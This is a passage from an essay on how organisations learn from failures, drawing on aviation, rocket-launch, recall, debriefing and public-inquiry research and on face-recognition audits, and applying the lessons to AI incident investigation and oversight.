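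Outside investigators help only with the questions they are allowed to ask. METR could confirm in detail what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would let anyone repeat METR's analysis, but they would not reveal why staff let a test continue.

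Some harm also does not appear in a developer's records. If the developer in the benefits case investigated itself, it could publish every log and correctly show that the model performed as it had in the test. But without the agency's payment software and appeals records, it could not explain why so many honest people lost their payments.

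## Studies of how organisations learn from accidents

METR agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's fixes would work, and it may take years to find out. Older industries already have years of records, so researchers can check whether airlines, launch organisations and carmakers that had failures had fewer afterwards. Other researchers have run experiments on single steps, such as discussing a mistake or admitting to one.

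### Airlines with varied accidents

In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied whether an airline learns more when its accidents have many different causes. They looked at 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997.

Two people read each NTSB report and sorted the causes into 23 categories. The researchers then scored the variety of each accident's causes with the standard formula −Σ p ln p, where p is each category's share of the causes. An accident with one cause scores 0. Two mechanical failures and a pilot error score 0.64, while a mechanical failure, a pilot error and a maintenance error score 1.10.

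The researchers combined each airline's scores over three years, giving recent years more weight, and compared the result with its accident rate the following year. They adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its earlier accidents.

Airlines whose accidents had more varied causes had lower rates of accidents and incidents. The average was about four per 100,000 departures. The rate was about 0.9 lower for an airline one standard deviation above average in the variety of causes within each accident, and about 1.7 lower for an airline one standard deviation above average in variety across its accidents. Airlines with more varied causes also later had fewer errors by pilots, ground crew and maintenance staff.

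Haunschild and Sullivan think that people tend to explain a simple accident simply, for example by blaming the pilot. One executive told them about two accidents within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the second, mechanics forgot to replace the engine covers, and the engines lost their oil in flight. Each accident had an obvious culprit, but when the airline looked at them together, it found that its pressure for on-time departures had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics. The airline might never have found this structural fault from either accident alone.

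The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, which fly only one or a few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn from the rest of the industry instead.

The causes came from NTSB reports, so "varied causes" may partly reflect more thorough investigation. Airlines with varied accidents also tended to have had more accidents, so the effects of variety and number are hard to separate. Either way, the finding is a reason for investigators to compare cases. An agency that reviewed only stopped benefit payments might conclude that they stopped because claimants lost their payslips. If it also reviewed a late pension and a duplicated letter, it might notice that nobody's contract covered the old payment software.

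### Rocket launches and a flaw in the method

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai report that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes.

In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank and hit a booster. The mission succeeded and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam from Columbia's tank broke its wing, and seven people died. This time investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. A launch record would list the Atlantis flight as a success, although it was a near miss with the same cause.

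Researchers who study how organisations learn from accidents often predict an organisation's next result from running totals of its past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method produces apparent evidence of learning even in random data.

The method can make organisations appear to learn from failure when they have not. If every launch has a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before, the total of past failures stays at one between the first failure and the second, while the total of past successes rises with each launch. The second failure ends this stretch, so it always comes when past successes are at their highest for the stretch. The same is true of every stretch between failures, so the method estimates that past successes make failure more likely. Because the overall failure rate is not rising, the method offsets this by estimating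 that past failures make failure less likely.

In the simulations, the method found a statistically significant effect about half the time or more, though chance alone should produce one only 5% of the time. The paper lists the launch study and the airline study among those using similar methods, but does not claim to refute them, because their adjustments may reduce the problem. The launch study seems more vulnerable to the problem, since it relied on running totals of both kinds. In the airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window, close to the remedy the paper recommends, and their main finding concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of accidents.

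The paper then uses a safer method on nearly 112,000 American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. When a patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient at that hospital was also more likely to die within a day, by about 0.7 percentage points on top of a normal risk of about 1%. If the hospital had learned from the death, its next patients should have done slightly better. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

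This is a fair warning against assuming that failure automatically leads to learning. But the test covered only the next ten operations, which usually took about three months, so a hospital that investigated a death and rewrote its rules a year later would appear to have learned nothing.

### Voluntary and compulsory recalls

An organisation's willingness to act on a finding may matter as much as the finding itself. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, compared carmakers' voluntary recalls with those forced by the regulator and found that voluntary recalls did more to reduce later compulsory ones. They suggest that companies look less deeply into what went wrong when they are forced to recall.

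Careful companies may also both recall cars voluntarily and build better ones, in which case they learned nothing from choosing to recall. A recall is voluntary only in a limited sense, because NHTSA can order one. The study compares two kinds of recall under that same threat, so it is not evidence that companies would do as well without a regulator.

Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022) found in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* that news coverage influenced manufacturers' voluntary recalls of products with severe faults, but not compulsory recalls or recalls for minor faults. Journalists therefore seem to affect what managers do when they have a choice.

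### Forgetting

Organisations gradually lose what they learn. Madsen and Desai found that launch organisations lost knowledge gained from both success and failure, but the knowledge gained from success faded faster (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

In 2015, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler described a cycle among drug companies. A serious error led a company to focus on safety. Over time, its focus shifted back to developing new products, which left it vulnerable to another serious error.

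OpenAI requires staff to either dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes or pause the work. Staff are most likely to follow this rule now, while everyone remembers July 2026. It will be hardest to follow when a new team is behind on a launch and has gone two years without a serious alert.

### Experiments on debriefs, accountability and blame

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers assign the treatment at random. But experiments usually study small tasks over short periods, so their evidence is strongest on the questions least relevant to inquiries.

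A debrief is a structured conversation after a task about what happened and why. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples totalling 2,136 people. The comparisons were often between people who had debriefed and people who had not, in both real work and simulations. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, so a typical person who had one did better than about 75% of those who had none. Teams and individuals benefited about equally.

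That is a large effect for something that takes so few resources. But debriefs help people who will soon do a similar task again and can change how they do it. The caseworker in the benefits case could debrief every week and still have twelve minutes per file, and the person who could rewrite the payment software would not attend.

Another set of experiments compares accountability for the process (how you decided) with accountability for the outcome (how it turned out). In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw asked business students to invest in one of two products, told them that their choice had done badly, and asked them to invest again. Students who expected to be judged on their decision process put less money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on results, which supports the no-blame approach.

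In a study published in 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters accountable for outcomes became more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for process were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Forecasters accountable for both had some of each advantage.

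A forecast is clearly right or wrong, but most organisations' results are harder to judge. The minister in the benefits case was accountable for the wrong outcome, the number of debts recorded. Outcome accountability could work for AI if the measure were the number of honest people the model flags, but someone would first have to count them.

Experiments on blame are most relevant to the safe harbour question. In a study published in 2014, Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Steven Salterio asked audit staff to imagine finding an error in a file. Some read about an office that punished mistakes and others about one that treated them as a chance to learn. The second group generally said they were more willing to report the error, though the scenario was hypothetical and their careers were not at stake.

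In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers legal protection for reporting their own mistakes. Their reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Most of the extra reports were probably of events that controllers had previously kept quiet about, since it is unlikely that flying in Denmark became three times as dangerous. There was no comparison group, but the change was large and sudden. This is the best available evidence on whether legal protection makes people speak more freely, at least where one person's licence is at stake rather than a company's legal defence.

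Amy Edmondson, a management professor at Harvard, asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame, and what share were treated as blameworthy. They usually said 2–5% deserved blame but 70–90% were treated that way. These figures come from conversations rather than a survey. Edmondson and Anita Tucker also watched nurses at work and found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met each day.

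### After a public inquiry

Letting people speak freely achieves little if nobody acts on what they say. *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations*, published in 2017 by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that the British Parliament's select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries since 1990. It put spending on inquiries at £639 million over 30 years.

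The exception that the Institute for Government praises most in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* is Sir Robert Francis's inquiry into poor hospital care in Mid Staffordshire. Parliament's health committee held its own investigation, and the Department of Health published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later. However, the count of six out of 68 measures parliamentary attention, and a government may carry out recommendations that no committee asks about.

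What governments did in response to inquiries is harder to count. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which investigated the murders of babies by the nurse Lucy Letby, examined what had become of earlier inquiries' recommendations in *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined*. From its table, The Independent's *Politicians and NHS criticised as they fail to carry out actions* counted 302 adopted recommendations out of more than 1,400, or about one in five. Some participants in the inquiry argued that the true record was considerably better, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded*. The count can be disputed only because nobody tracked the recommendations at the time. In February 2026 the Thirlwall Inquiry (2026) published a new version of the table with notes from the health department and NHS England.

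The one-in-five figure can't be compared directly with the NTSB's 82%, or with the finding that Latin American governments acted at least partly on most of their truth commissions' recommendations, because they measure different things. If a government receives 100 recommendations, accepts 50 and completes 45, it has implemented 45% of all the recommendations and 90% of those it accepted. If it has also started work on the other five it accepted, it has acted at least partly on all 50.

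### Dashboards and monitors

The British government now keeps a public record of inquiry recommendations. In its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025), it admitted that accountability for recommendations accepted by previous governments had too often been insufficient. It left Parliament to decide on the proposal for a permanent monitoring committee.

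The UK government published its first dashboards tracking inquiry recommendations in July 2025, for the inquiries into the contaminated blood scandal and the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. They show each recommendation, the government's response and any progress. People can search the Grenfell dashboard by the "owner" of a recommendation (UK government, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations*, 2025). The Post Office inquiry got a dashboard in March 2026. Dixon (2026), a minister, wrote to the London Assembly that month that the dashboards would cover all inquiries from 2024 onwards and be updated quarterly. Others have followed, including one in October for the Cranston Inquiry (Cabinet Office, *Cranston Inquiry recommendations*, 2026).

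The UK government's dashboard for the Post Office inquiry sorts recommendations by whether the government accepted, rejected or acknowledged them, and by whether the work is complete or in progress (*Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026). It has no category for changes that were completed but did not work. The government also assesses its own work.

Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK built a tracker to rival the government's. *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* rates the pandemic inquiry's first 36 recommendations. In September 2026 the group judged that 11 were on track, 13 had made moderate progress and six had made little. The government had rejected the other six. Both the group and the government have an interest in the ratings, but their interests differ, so the places where the two trackers disagree are useful.

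The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also follows up on missing responses itself. According to its *Inquiry Recommendations*, if an institution does not publish a response, the inquiry writes again, then publicly announces that it has written, and finally asks for the reasons and publishes them.

Other inquiries have had stronger powers to follow up their recommendations. Ireton (2025), in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*, describes how the inquiry into child sexual abuse required institutions to publish plans within six months. It could compel a witness statement from those that did not, and refusing was a crime. The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing made named people in each organisation give statements about progress, and questioned some of them in public. These powers end when the inquiry does, which is usually when the long work of carrying out its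 recommendations begins.

After bushfires killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria in 2009, a royal commission asked for an independent monitor to report to the state's parliament for four years. The monitor had a team of four and visited sites instead of relying on written assurances. Each department named a senior official to deal with him. Ireton reports that in some cases such monitors have led to every accepted recommendation being implemented.

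This is the most impressive figure in the literature, but much of the evidence comes from people who worked as monitors. The percentage also excludes recommendations the government rejected. Governments that agree to a monitor presumably already intend to act. Australia did not appoint one for Robodebt, and two of the royal commission's most important recommendations have still not been fully implemented.

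### Findings about AI

The best-known case of an AI finding that led to better products is a test that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018 of commercial programs that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 with two more companies and published the results the next year.

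| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, performed about as badly as the named companies had originally. This is unusually good evidence that a published finding changed how developers built a product, but it isn't conclusive because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first test.

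The audit had several helpful features. It named the companies, told them privately before publication, measured something they could fix by retraining, and used a test that anyone could repeat.

In 2021 Samuel Dooley and colleagues tested face detection by Amazon, Google and Microsoft on photographs that they had blurred or otherwise degraded. The systems failed more often on people who were older or had darker skin. Companies had fixed the fault that the original test measured, but related faults remained. By then IBM had left the general facial recognition business, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that guesses gender, so nobody can repeat the original test on Microsoft's current products.

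In 2024, Nari Johnson and colleagues studied 40 cases in which an organisation dropped a system altogether. In a typical case, somebody discovered a harm, worked out its cause and publicised it, and an argument followed before the organisation decided to stop. Researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab had earlier identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had cancelled. The most common reason was the agency's own doubt that the system worked, and the second most common was outside criticism.

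Both studies looked only at abandoned systems. If campaigners had opposed 30 of the 40, that would mean little without a count of campaigns against systems that survived. Still, the Cardiff result suggests that an investigator who wants an agency to drop the benefits model might do better to show that two thirds of its flags are wrong than that it is unfair, although both are true.

In a 2026 survey commissioned by IBM, 80% of executives said that AI incidents had reached their company's leadership, and 40% of those companies had changed how they governed AI. If both figures are right, about a third of the companies surveyed made a change. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it benefits if people believe that incidents are common and most firms have not responded. The executives were also reporting on their own companies, and a change in governance could be anything from a new committee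 to a new rule about who may stop a launch.

### Six conditions for a finding to change practice

Six conditions recur in the studies and case histories. The ratings below are judgements about how far the evidence shows that each one helps.

| Condition | In other fields | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| A named recipient | Suggestive | Suggestive |
| A deadline for replying | Suggestive | Untested |
| Public tracking | Suggestive | Suggestive |
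| Power to compel evidence | Well supported for finding causes, suggestive for change | Untested |
| A cost to ignoring the finding | Well supported | Suggestive |
| Staff who remember | Suggestive | Untested |

Ireton advises inquiries to name the office responsible for acting on a recommendation and to avoid phrases like "the Government should consider". Australia's experience with that wording in the Robodebt report supports her advice. For AI, the evidence is the face audit, where the named companies improved and the others lagged.

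A deadline for answering recommendations reliably produces replies, but a reply can be a refusal. The FAA must by law answer the NTSB by a deadline, yet it has left recommendations open for many years. A deadline probably helps mainly by giving journalists and committees a date on which to complain.

Public tracking works best when it measures results rather than actions, such as a ministry issuing new guidance. Buolamwini and Raji, for example, showed that a product still failed on 17% of darker-skinned women. The equivalent for the benefits agency would be a monthly count of honest people whose payments stopped.

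The Robodebt report could trace a piece of legal advice from person to person because the inquiry had the power to compel evidence, while other investigations depended on goodwill. This power helps investigators find the right cause, but it does not ensure that anyone removes that cause. No published inquiry has yet used such powers on a leading AI developer.

Consequences for ignoring a finding have the widest support. Injuries fell after mines had to disclose their safety records, and the threat of a recall order stands behind voluntary recalls. Such consequences also have the clearest drawback, because people stay silent when they suffer for speaking up, as the Danish controllers' earlier reports suggest. Organisations should therefore face consequences for failing to fix a known fault, not for admitting to it.

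Learning from an accident also depends on staff who remember it, which is the easiest condition to overlook. Children's heart surgery at a hospital in Bristol led to a major inquiry in the 1990s. Combining such surgery into fewer, larger units took well over a decade and the "unrelenting commitment of a few individuals", according to Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change*. AI developers are young companies with high staff turnover, and they replace their models within months, so a lesson that only one engineer remembers will not last long. A written test can remain in use after the people who wrote it leave, provided that it records why it exists, because otherwise somebody will eventually delete it to save time.

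A regulator could test some of these conditions fairly cheaply. Suppose 40 agencies use payment software with the same fault. The regulator randomly chooses 20 to receive an ordinary warning, and sends the other 20 a warning that names an official and sets a 90-day deadline. A year later, inspectors find that six agencies in the first group and 12 in the second have fixed the software. Even a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in nine if the two warnings worked equally well. The regulator would need several rounds of warnings, or several countries willing to pool their results, before it could be sure that the deadline and the name had made a difference.
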